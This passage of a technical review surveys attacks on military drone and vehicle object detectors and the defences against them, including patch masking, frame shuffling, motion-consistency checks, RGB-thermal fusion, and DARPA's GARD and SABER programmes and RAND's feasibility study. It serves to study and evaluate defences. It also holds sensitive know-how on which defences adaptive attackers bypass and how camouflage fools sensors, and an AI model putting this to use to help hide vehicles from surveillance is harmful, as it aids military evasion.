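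Some defences seem to resist this because they give the attacker no usable gradient. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, and the gradient is zero. Attackers get round this by compressing the image normally when they compute the score, then treating compression as if it changed nothing when they compute the gradient. If a defence makes random choices, attackers average over many draws, as they do for random viewing angles.

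*DetectorGuard* (2021) lists LGS and another early patch defence as vulnerable to attackers who know about them. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks also substantially bypassed newer defences, although defences that had complex or random components, or that looked for properties common to all patches, resisted relatively well.

Defenders reply that a real attacker seldom knows the defence. *ARMOR* makes this argument, calls a patch computed on a public model the most practical attack, and uses that attack to judge whether a defence is worth deploying. The argument seems right for a pattern that someone painted on a truck months before it met a particular drone. It becomes weaker the longer a defence stays in service unchanged, because the other side can recover crashed drones and test patterns on them. If the defence is a published cleaner in front of a public detector, the attacker has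 most of what they need from the start.

How much a result shows depends on what the attacker knew. ARMOR's researchers ran adaptive attacks on their own method but only partly adaptive ones on most of the rival methods. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, but Pathak and colleagues did not, and neither did Kumar and Agarwal, who used ready-made patches. Masking certificates don't depend on such tests, because the proof allows for an attacker with full knowledge.

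### Small computers and small targets

At SCOUT's speed of about 0.02 seconds per frame, the 121 detector runs that ObjectSeeker needs would take about 2.5 seconds, and processing 2,000 noisy copies would take about 42 seconds. Xiang and colleagues estimate that eight graphics processors and further optimisation could cut their method's time to 0.04 seconds per image, but a small interceptor can't carry that many. Adversarial training and ARMOR add no processing time in flight, and Pathak's cleaner adds about 4%. All three should fit on a small drone, but none comes with a guarantee.

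Masking can also fail on distant cars because it leaves too little of the car visible. In the wide-angle camera described earlier, a car 100 metres away is about 36 by 14 pixels. A 2-metre roof patch covers the middle 14 pixels of its length, so a mask that removes the patch leaves at most 11 pixels at each end. If the car is not recognisable from those pixels, no arrangement of masks can recover it. The 1% patch in the ObjectSeeker tests would be about 13 metres wide on the ground at that distance, assuming a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, and would cover the whole car.

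Cleaning an image can also remove the target. From far away, a car is a small, sharp-edged patch of colour on a plain background, similar to what LGS and PAD look for. Pathak and colleagues left out objects that filled less than 0.1% of the image. With the same camera, a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide drops below that limit at about 74 metres, so their results don't cover the distances at which a surveillance drone would often first see it.

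## Tests of defences that compare frames or sensors

A car 100 metres below a drone may cover too few pixels for a single-image defence, but one second of SCOUT's video contains 48 pictures of it. A truck driving at 20 metres a second moves about 42 centimetres between frames, or 3 pixels in the wide-angle camera at that distance. If the camera is steady and the truck's box jumps 30 pixels between frames, the truck would have to be travelling at 200 metres a second. Real objects also keep their class, so a detection that changes from truck to person for two frames is suspicious too.

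Perturbations computed separately for each frame can cause such jumps. A pattern painted on the truck often doesn't, because it moves with the truck and looks almost the same from one frame to the next. Comparing frames should therefore work better against altered video than against altered vehicles.

### Voting over five frames

The simplest way to use several frames is to accept the majority answer. Suppose a detector misses a truck in 20% of frames and the misses are independent. A vote over five frames fails if at least three of them are wrong, which has a probability of

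10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If a detector misses a truck in 20% of frames, and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames cuts the error rate to about 6%. Voting does not help if a patch on the roof hides the truck in every frame, because all five votes are wrong, and fifty votes would be no better. If the patch hides the truck in 60% of frames, independently, voting helps the attacker, because the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

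Real cases lie between these extremes, but five frames at SCOUT's speed span only a tenth of a second, so they are nearly identical. Spreading the votes over several seconds gives more varied views but delays the decision.

*PAT* (2021), a method for spotting attacked videos, limits false alarms by flagging a video only when at least three frames look adversarial. Its AUC is 94.2%, which is the probability that it ranks a random attacked video above a random clean one. But because the threshold is fixed, longer clips are more likely to trigger false alarms. If each clean frame independently had a 5% chance of looking adversarial, the rule would wrongly flag about 0.1% of five-frame clips and 32% of 40-frame clips. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes counting only attacks that last longer than the gap in detections that a tracker can tolerate.

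### Changing the order of the frames

Many attacks on video classifiers work only if each altered frame stays in its place. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests a defence that randomises the frame order. The test used 1,900 clips from Kinetics-400 that four classifiers all labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. An attacker who had each classifier's weights and could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels cut accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. Shuffling the frames raised accuracy above 50% for three of the four classifiers, whether within groups of four frames or across the whole clip.

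These classifiers can still recognise clean clips after the frames are shuffled because they rely mostly on scenery and objects. Even when the researchers filled a clip with copies of one frame, which removes all motion, accuracy stayed between 62% and 69%. The classifiers always recognised a shuffled clip of someone riding a horse, since the horse and the farm are visible throughout. They did much worse on a clip of someone eating crisps in front of a plain wooden wall, where only the movement was distinctive.

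Shuffling also leaves some motion intact, because neighbouring frames sometimes stay in ascending order by chance. The horse still moves from left to right, though unevenly. In a test on artificial clips that could be classified only by their direction of motion, a network scored 28.7% after complete shuffling, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

The perturbations are much more fragile. Hwang and colleagues filled whole clips with copies of a single attacked frame, so that the perturbation stayed on the picture it was made for but also appeared at every other position in the clip. Accuracy rose to between 46% and 61%, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a perturbation can fail when it is moved to a different position.

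The finished defence builds a new clip by repeatedly picking a random position near the original one and copying a short sequence of frames from there. For the classifier I3D, it picks positions up to three frames away and copies four frames at a time. It builds ten such clips, runs the classifier on each, and combines the ten answers.

| Classifier | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence | Clean, with defence |
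| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I3D | 0.3% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 89.1% | 95.9% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 70.3% | 88.1% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 37.6% | 90.8% |

The last two classifiers benefit less because a perturbation made for one frame also works on nearby frames. An existing method that removes noise from the images did much better for X3D, at 74.4%.

The defence also restored I3D to 97.7% against an attack on a single frame and to 82.8% against flicker. An attacker who knew about the shuffling and optimised over random frame orders still left I3D at 97.6%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible orders for such an attack to cover. But an attacker who did not know about the shuffling did more damage, leaving I3D at 94.1%. The informed attacker could have used that same attack, so the informed attack was probably too weak to test the defence properly.

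A pattern that is identical in every frame would be a harder test, because changing the frame order leaves it unchanged. Without any defence, these patterns cut the four classifiers' accuracy to between 8% and 28%. The researchers didn't include such patterns in their comparison of defences, although a painted vehicle is closer to this case than to a perturbation that changes from frame to frame.

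Shuffling frames is an option for software that classifies surveillance clips by what they show. It can't protect the software that steers a drone, because that software relies on a tracker, which needs its frames in order.

### Adversarial training on video

Adversarial training keeps the frames in order and adds no computation in flight, but it is slow on video because every attack step has to process a whole clip. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, shortened training by using a single attack step per update. Single-step training alone tends to produce weak defences, so their method, VFAT-WS, also changes the training clips.

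The defence splits each frame into a blurred image and the remaining fine detail, then moves the detail to a different frame. For example, the detail from frame 7 might lie over the blurred image of frame 1. Adversarial noise sits mostly in fine detail, so scrambling it discourages the network from relying on it. A stronger version also mixes the detail across space and time. The training loss penalises the network if its predictions for the mildly altered clip differ from those for attacked clips, including the strongly altered ones.

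The researchers trained with changes of up to 8 brightness levels and tested on UCF-101 with larger changes made by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. "PGD training" in the table is the usual method with several attack steps.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Attacked, 10 levels | Attacked, 16 levels | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3D ResNet-18, ordinary | 51% | 2% | 1% | – |
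| 3D ResNet-18, PGD training | 43% | 30% | 25% | 102 min |
| 3D ResNet-18, VFAT-WS | 45% | 36% | 31% | 40 min |
| Video Swin Transformer, ordinary | 60% | 3% | 2% | – |
| Video Swin Transformer, PGD training | 40% | 27% | 22% | 372 min |
| Video Swin Transformer, VFAT-WS | 62% | 46% | 37% | 115 min |

On the transformer, VFAT-WS took about a third as long as PGD training and lost no clean accuracy. The abstract's speed-up of "nearly 490%" is relative to a slower method that took 236 minutes on another network. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy under PGD attacks, but several of these figures are higher than the same network's clean accuracy. A working attack shouldn't improve accuracy, so the AutoAttack figures are more reliable.

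The transformer trained with VFAT-WS averaged 41% accuracy against nine other kinds of attack, compared with 13% after ordinary training. Despite this large improvement, it was still wrong more than half the time under attack, which makes it a poor basis for automatic decisions.

### Checking movement against earlier frames

Other defences leave the model unchanged and look for inconsistencies in its output. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) compares neighbouring frames to find attacked videos, then uses filters to reduce the perturbation. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) predicts the current frame by estimating how each pixel has moved since an earlier frame (optical flow) and shifting the earlier pixels accordingly. It then runs the model on both the predicted and real frames. A large difference between the two outputs suggests an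 attack.

For object detectors, AdvIT measures how well the boxes in the two frames overlap. With changes of up to 16 brightness levels, its AUC was 88.3% using one earlier frame and 97.9% using five. With changes of up to 32 levels, the figures were 83.5% and 95.2%. An AUC covers every alarm threshold, so an operator can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use. The overlap measure doesn't use class labels, so it would miss an attack that turns a tank into a lorry without moving its box.

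Xiao and colleagues report that AdvIT detects attacks almost as well when the attacker knows about the check, but the attacks they tested used faint perturbations. When a patch is painted on a truck, optical flow moves the patch along with the truck, so the patch appears in both the predicted frame and the real one, and the detector makes the same mistake in both. AdvIT takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds per check, while SCOUT has about 0.02 seconds per frame.

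PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) describe in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, compares an object's movement with its label. A small recurrent network predicts the object's class using only the position, height and width of its bounding box in successive frames. If the detector labels the object "person" but the box is wide and moves like a car, the software raises an alarm.

On dashcam footage, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. It caught more than 99% of patches that made a car look like a person when the attacker didn't know about the defence. When the attacker knew about it, PercepGuard caught 99% of the smallest patches and 86% of the largest. If the attacker could alter everything in the picture except the sky, the detection rate fell to 42%.

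The researchers also drove behind a vehicle that had a television screen on its back or images projected onto it, and PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. PercepGuard can decide from five frames, which Man and colleagues equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their dashcam dataset has only five frames a second, so in those tests five frames covered nearly a second of movement.

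PercepGuard did less well in other teams' tests. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. A detection rate of 99% with 5% false alarms would give a score of about 0.97 on equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which an attack shifted the bounding boxes slightly without changing the object's class. Attacks designed to stay consistent over time can weaken such checks.

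Unusual but harmless scenes also cause false alarms. When Xie and colleagues tested a similar check, VOGUES, for FlyTrap, it raised alarms on 3.7% of normal tracking and 66.3% of tracking that involved an ordinary umbrella.

In drone footage, movement distinguishes people from vehicles better than it distinguishes one type of vehicle from another. A tank and a lorry on the same road can have bounding boxes of similar size that move at similar speeds. If a patch hides a lorry from the first frame, there is no track for the defence to check.

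### Colour and thermal cameras together

Adding a thermal camera can help where adding more frames can't, because a painted pattern may barely change the thermal image. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways of using the colour and thermal cameras together. Early fusion merges the images before detection. In *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026), for example, the thermal image replaces the blue channel of the colour image, so the detector still receives three channels. Mid fusion merges the features that the network extracts from each image, and late fusion merges the finished detections. The fourth option is to run two independent detectors.

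When software detects objects separately in each camera's images, the result depends on how it combines the detections. Suppose two cameras each miss 10% of trucks, independently. Software that accepts a detection from either camera misses 1% of trucks, while software that requires both misses 19%. If paint then hides the trucks completely from the colour camera, the first rule misses 10% of them and the second misses all of them. Accepting a detection from either camera makes trucks harder to hide, but a decoy then has to cause a false detection in only one camera.

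Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tested three colour-infrared detectors on drone images of vehicles. Without an attack, the detectors had an mAP of 84% to 91%. A patch called YOLOPatch reduced this only to between 68% and 78%. The researchers attribute such resistance to the evidence that remains in the other image, although they also simulated the patch's effect in the infrared image.

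The paper's own attack cut mAP to about 20% on all three detectors. It adds a patch that resembles rust or dried mud, then uses software to shift the vehicle slightly in the infrared image so that the two images no longer line up. This shift raised the success rate from 44% to 60% against the detector used to compute the attack. Paint can't move a vehicle's heat, so the experiment doesn't show that a ground crew could produce the shift.

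Fusion depends heavily on the alignment of the thermal and colour images, which can also fail by accident. If the thermal frame is 50 milliseconds older than the colour frame and a truck crosses the view at 20 metres a second, the truck's position differs by a metre between the two frames. At a distance of 100 metres, that is about 7 pixels in the wide-angle camera, or a fifth of the length of a car.

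The clothing made by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues is stronger physical evidence because it affects both cameras without any editing. Some areas carry printed colours and others carry thin aluminium film, which changes the thermal image. The researchers computed the layout with full knowledge of the detectors. They then filmed five volunteers from all sides at 2 to 15 metres, indoors and outdoors, and collected 5,220 pairs of images. These are the shares of people that each detector missed:

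| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion | 15% | 16% | 74% |
| Mid fusion | 20% | 22% | 77% |
| Late fusion | 15% | 15% | 79% |
| Colour only | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| Thermal only | 12% | 10% | 64% |

The computed clothing averaged 71.0%, down from 99.6% in simulation. Unlike the aerial patch trials, this trial included a physical random pattern, which had almost no effect, so the computed layout mattered. None of the three fusion methods did better than the single cameras. The last two rows count each camera separately. If the two cameras' misses were independent, both would miss the same person about 39% of the time, so accepting a detection from either camera might still help.

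In simulation, clothing designed to fool one fusion arrangement sometimes failed against another. For example, a pattern designed for the early-fusion detector fooled the late-fusion detector only 11% of the time. Optimising against all four arrangements together raised the success rate against detectors left out of the optimisation to between 76% and 99%. These results don't show that a similar covering would hide a truck from a drone, because they concern people at close range and a vehicle's heat changes with its engine and the sun.

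### Lidar and other sensors

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, so the software can use it to check the size of a box. A person 1.7 metres tall at 10 metres is about 121 pixels tall in the wide-angle camera. If a patch shrinks the box to 73 pixels while the lidar still measures 10 metres, the implied height is 73 × 10 / 711, or about 1 metre. The software can reject that height as too short for an adult.

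Man and colleagues used a driving simulator to measure the value of extra sensors. They gave PercepGuard the car's own speed and its speed relative to the other object, then let an informed attacker falsify the readings from one or more sensors.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- |
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and lidar | 98% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85% |
| All three | 73% |

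Losing the lidar made little difference because the change in the bounding box's size already shows relative speed. The car's own speed was more useful than the lidar, since it shows whether a supposed pedestrian is keeping pace with traffic. An attacker would find it very hard to control all three sensors at once outside a simulator.

Attackers can also target lidar, for instance by creating points where there is no object. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses motion to predict where objects should be and compares the predictions with what the lidar detects. The method identified false cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and ran 41 checks a second. The paper also cites work on physical attacks that hide objects from a car's camera and lidar at the same time.

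*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concerns attacks on the timing between sensors. If lidar data arrive late, the software compares an object's current position in the camera image with its old position in the lidar data, so the combined result can be wrong even when each sensor is working perfectly. *AD²* (2026) proposes a learned check for driving systems that uses overlapping views from several cameras as well as successive moments. SCOUT's vision chain has one camera, so a similar drone would need extra hardware to use any of these cross-checks.

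## Government test programmes and feasibility studies

The teams that developed the defences described so far mostly chose their own images, patches and attackers, so their results are hard to compare. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, tried to create common tests through Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme it announced in 2019. According to *GARD*, DARPA's summary of the programme, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and the usual measures of robustness might not be relevant to security. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

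Researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago built the programme's tools and released them publicly. The main ones are Armory, which runs the same attacks against different defences, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches.

Armory's *Scenarios* lists the tests. Each one specifies the images, a trained model, the attacker's goal and permitted changes, and the scoring method. Several assume that a person watches the system only passively or not at all, so the attacker may make any change that a person would miss at a quick glance. The results below date from 2020 to early 2022 and use models that are now old, so they are more useful for comparing attacks and defences than for predicting how a current detector would perform.

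### Overhead and satellite images

RESISC-45 is a set of 31,500 overhead images of 45 kinds of scene, such as airports and harbours. Without an attack, the test model classified 93% of scenes correctly. The attacker had to compute one pattern for all images, which is closer to what a physical attack would require. A faint universal perturbation reduced accuracy to 6%, and a patch covering up to a quarter of the image reduced it to 23%.

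JPEG compression raised accuracy under the faint perturbation from 6% to 40%, but lowered it under the patch from 23% to 21%. The attacker computed both patterns on the model without compression, so an attacker who planned for compression might do better. The test also had no plain patch as a control. Because a patch can cover a quarter of the scene, some of its effect may come from hiding objects rather than from its pattern.

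The xView test uses satellite images containing 62 classes of object. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, had a low mAP even without an attack. These are the results for 100 images:

| Attack | Patch width | mAP | mAP with JPEG compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.284 | 0.232 |
| Masked PGD | 50 pixels | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 75 pixels | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| Masked PGD | 100 pixels | 0.076 | 0.092 |
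| Robust DPatch | 50 pixels | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 pixels | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 pixels | 0.173 | 0.165 |

Masked PGD is projected gradient descent confined to the patch. Robust DPatch also averages over changes such as rotation and brightness, which a printed patch would have to withstand. Robust DPatch reduced mean average precision (mAP) by 32% to 39%, compared with 50% to 75% for masked PGD. Compression lowered the score by 0.052 on clean images and raised it by at most 0.023 under attack, so it would do more harm than good unless attacks were very common.

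Each pixel in xView covers about 30 centimetres of ground, so a 75-pixel patch would be about 22 metres wide. A 5-metre car would be only 17 pixels long. The result is therefore relevant to a painted warehouse roof or a very large sheet, but not to a patch that a vehicle could carry.

### Edited video

Armory's video test uses the UCF-101 action clips and assumes that the attacker made the video and altered it before distributing it. Such an attack could affect an analyst who searches footage from the internet, but not a drone that records its own. The classifier identified the action correctly in 92 of 100 unaltered clips.

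| Attack | Accuracy | Accuracy with video compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flicker, least visible version | 51% | 44% |
| Flicker, most visible version | 37% | 38% |
| Patterned border, 10% of the picture | 0% | 3% |
| Patch, 10% of the picture | 2% | 1% |
| Frame saliency, 1 brightness level | 0% | 81% |
| Frame saliency, 2 brightness levels | 0% | 47% |
| Frame saliency, 4 brightness levels | 0% | 23% |

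The frame saliency attack alters the frames that most affect the classifier's answer. Compression largely undid the weakest version of this attack but did almost nothing against the border attack. Anyone who tested only against the weakest version of frame saliency would wrongly conclude that compression nearly solves the problem.

The accuracy figures also don't show how far each attack pushed the correct action down the classifier's ranking. The correct action was still among the five highest-scoring labels in 96% of clips after the frame-saliency attacks in the table, but in 25% after the border attack. An analyst who searched by the top five labels would therefore still find most clips altered by the frame-saliency attacks but miss most of those altered by the border.

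### Simulated driving scenes

Armory supplies scenes that contain a green screen for its detection tests in the CARLA driving simulator. Software replaces the screen with a patch and adjusts the colours to match the light in the scene. In one version, the detector receives only a colour image, while in another it also receives a depth image, which the attacker can't change. Each row of the table covers only ten images.

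| Patch | mAP, colour only | False objects per image, colour only | Objects missed, colour only | mAP, colour and depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.8 → 7.6 | 37% → 40% | 0.51 → 0.48 |
| Medium | 0.48 → 0.24 | 1.2 → 12.4 | 39% → 39% | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Large | 0.38 → 0.17 | 1.0 → 10.3 | 36% → 37% | 0.46 → 0.42 |

Colour alone cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP) by about half, almost entirely by making it report objects that weren't there. It missed hardly any more real objects than before. Such a patch wouldn't hide a truck, but it could confuse software that chooses its own targets.

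The depth image made the detector much more resistant, but a second sensor doesn't always help. In another Armory test, a network combined radar and optical satellite images to classify land. A patch covering 5% of either image, with the other untouched, cut accuracy on 1,000 test items from 58% to zero. The attacker changed pixel values directly, including those in the radar data, which is far easier than changing what a radar receives.

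A small effect can also mean that the attack was weak. In a later set of 20 simulated scenes viewed from above, Robust DPatch lowered mean average precision only from 0.78 to 0.69, but another patch method lowered it to 0.01.

The tracking test has 20 simulated videos of pedestrians, and the attacker must use the same patch in every frame. The tracker is GOTURN, which Wiyatno and Xu fooled with posters. The patch attack reduced the average overlap between the tracker's box and the pedestrian from 0.59 to 0.18. With video compression, the overlap was 0.50 without an attack and still 0.18 with one.

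### APRICOT and what common tests leave out

APRICOT contains over 1,000 photographs of ordinary scenes, each with a printed patch meant to make a detector report a nonexistent object from one of ten classes. The patches come in two shapes, and their makers computed them on three detectors. Armory scores an attack by treating the patch as if it were the false object, so a high mean average precision (mAP) means the attack worked. With Faster R-CNN, the score was only 5.7%, and JPEG compression reduced it to 4.6%.

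A companion set replaces the printed patches with green screens, photographed at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. On this set, the same kind of attack scored 64% with Robust DPatch and 91% with masked PGD. Printing probably explains part of the gap between 5.7% and 64%, but many APRICOT patches target one of the other two detectors, so the 5.7% score also reflects failures to transfer between detectors. The published averages don't separate the two effects.

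Researchers can't use APRICOT to test adaptive attacks, because the patches in its photographs are already printed and can't be changed to counter a new defence. They can change the rendered patches in the other set, but those patches are never printed or photographed with a real camera.

Shared tests show that compression works as a defence against faint changes but fails against patches, borders and posters. This would be hard to establish from separate studies that used different images. However, the samples are often too small to rank defences that perform similarly. Even with 100 clips, a measured accuracy of 81% is compatible with a true value from about 72% to 88%. None of these tests is closed-loop.

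In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said that the agency had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the US armed forces adopt AI. He said that the office could adapt the tools to military needs. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. The article doesn't name any fielded system that uses GARD's tools.

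### RAND's study of feasibility

GARD mostly studied how well defences work once an attack reaches the model. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, examined whether an enemy could carry out such an attack at all. In its scenario, US forces use AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted radio traffic for a valuable enemy object. People check whatever the software finds, so the enemy's aim is to keep the software from detecting the object.

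The study left out decoys. It also left out attacks on stored or transmitted data, because an intruder with that much access to the network could do more destructive things than alter pixels.

The first experiment measured the value of spying on the model. A small network classified 73% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The attacker used the one-step gradient method and could change every pixel, but knew more or less about the network:

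| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- |
| The model's weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping model weights and training data secret. Their results only modestly support this, since an attacker who knew neither still reduced the network's accuracy to 18%, where guessing would give 10%. They note that CIFAR-10 images are very similar, which makes it easy to build a good substitute model. Blurring the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera raised the network's accuracy only from 18% to 20%.

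The researchers also tested two defences. One split the training data into three parts, trained a model on each, and switched to a spare if the enemy stole the first model. Under the same attack, these weaker models scored only 10% to 12%, while a model trained on all the data scored 18%. The other defence scrambled the pixels in a secret order before the network received them. This made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy by about 20%, because such networks rely on neighbouring pixels.

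### Scale as an obstacle

RAND's second experiment was the desert trial with a Jeep described earlier, in which Hartnett and colleagues found that no patch worked. But the feasibility study reports that with the drone at about 100 feet (30 metres), patches made two of the models draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one. Above that height, the patches had no effect. The two accounts are compatible if splitting the box doesn't count as success, and it shouldn't for an attacker who wants to hide the Jeep.

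The xView model often classified the Jeep as a building even without a patch. A test counts that as an error, but the model still detected an object, which an analyst could inspect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against a distant surveillance aircraft. The size needed depends on the lens as well as the distance. If a 1.2-metre patch stops working at 30 metres, it would need to be 400 metres wide to cover as many pixels from 10 kilometres away with the same camera. A lens with ten times the magnification would reduce that to 40 metres, which is still too large for a truck.

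The study also argues that hiding a moving vehicle would fail even if the patch worked 99% of the time. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, and a good algorithm could turn those detections into a track. This assumes that errors are independent from one frame to the next, but real misses tend to come in runs, so the gaps could be much longer. Even a gap of 3.3 seconds is too long for SCOUT's tracker, and a truck driving at 20 metres a second would travel 66 metres in that time.

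Du's roof patches worked on moving cars from 40 metres up, at least against a known detector, so the claim that a mobile vehicle can't usefully carry a patch on its roof is too strong for short range. A small attack drone comes that close at the end of its approach, even if a surveillance aircraft never does.

Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against patches by enlarging and shrinking each image and running detectors trained for different scales, because a patch that works at one size would probably fail at another. Hartnett's patch that failed after slight shrinking supports the idea, but the study does not test this defence.

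### Cheaper ways to hide

For radar, the RAND team simulated small metal reflectors that show up as bright spots. Placing them on vehicles reduced a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. The reflectors would also attract attention, since bright spots usually mean something man-made.

For intercepted speech, crude methods disrupted speaker identification more than a computed perturbation did. The software's accuracy fell from 82% to 70% with imperceptible computed noise, to 56% with ordinary static, and to 32% with a lower sampling rate. The computed noise was designed to fool speech-to-text software rather than speaker identification, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. It still supports the study's wider point that an enemy often has easier options.

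A pattern that fools a camera would not affect radar or radio interception, but combining sensors requires care. The study cites the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car with lidar, radar and a camera killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never detected that she was crossing the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking each object continuously, regardless of how it is classified, instead of combining the sensors' outputs by voting.

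RAND's "Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence" concludes that attacks meant to hide objects are possible in theory but infeasible in most cases, and pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The RAND researchers also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples. The conclusion is well supported for distant surveillance with several sensors. It has little bearing on a cheap drone with one camera at close range, and none on decoys.

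The Dutch TNO attack on military imagery did work at long range, but only by altering the video itself, which RAND's study left out.

### SABER

DARPA treats the question as more open than RAND did. Its *SABER* describes the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness programme, announced in March 2025. It states that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings.

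DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published results as an upper limit that real attacks may not reach. Earlier studies often gave the attacker the model's weights and perfect control of a single image. In the field, the attacker has to obtain that information and deliver the attack while the vehicle, the target, the light and the weather all change.

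A combination of attack methods could do more harm than any one used alone. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, said that researchers had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the data used for retraining. For example, jamming could cut a drone off from its operator before a misleading pattern came into view, so that nobody could correct the error.

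SABER will pay a "red team" to attack vehicles that already exist, in two exercises. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out the differences:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | colour and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar, radar, vegetation index | colour camera, possibly thermal |
| Light | surroundings and its own lights | surroundings only |
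| Movement | along fairly predictable paths | in any direction |
| Red team's aim | lower its average speed | make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |

Both exercises are closed-loop, unlike Armory's tests. The drone should be the easier target for a visual attack because it has fewer sensors to check against one another, although it moves more freely, so the angle from which it will see a pattern is harder to predict. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one bidder assumes that the ground vehicle will come from RACER, the agency's off-road driving programme. DARPA neither confirms nor corrects this in its answer.

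The red team starts without passwords or model weights but may use hacking to get them. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows, from full access to almost none. That could settle how much secrecy protects a real system, which RAND's experiment with small photographs could only partly address. The attacks must work through the AI, so the team may not hack the steering directly, even though a real enemy might prefer to.

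### How SABER will score attacks

Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the three weights *θ* add up to 1. A better attack has a lower *P* and so a higher *R*. By the last of the four experiments in each exercise, the red team should raise *R* by 40%.

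Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 5 metres a second to 3, so *P* is 0.6, while *T* and *C* are both 0.5. With equal weights, *R* is 1.88. If the team then halves the time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further, *R* rises by 45% to 2.73, which meets the target. Anyone judging the danger to a vehicle would therefore need *P* as well as the combined score.

### Progress to late 2026

DARPA's schedule allows four months for preparation, nine for the ground vehicle, nine for the drone and two to finish. The agency planned to start in November 2025, but the contracts came later. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced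 a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

If the schedule runs from February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise should last from about June 2026 to February 2027, followed by the drone exercise. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

The results of DARPA's red-team exercises may never be public in any detail, because participants need a secret-level security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The programme does not include developing defences, but the red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds.

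## Evidence from war and military exercises

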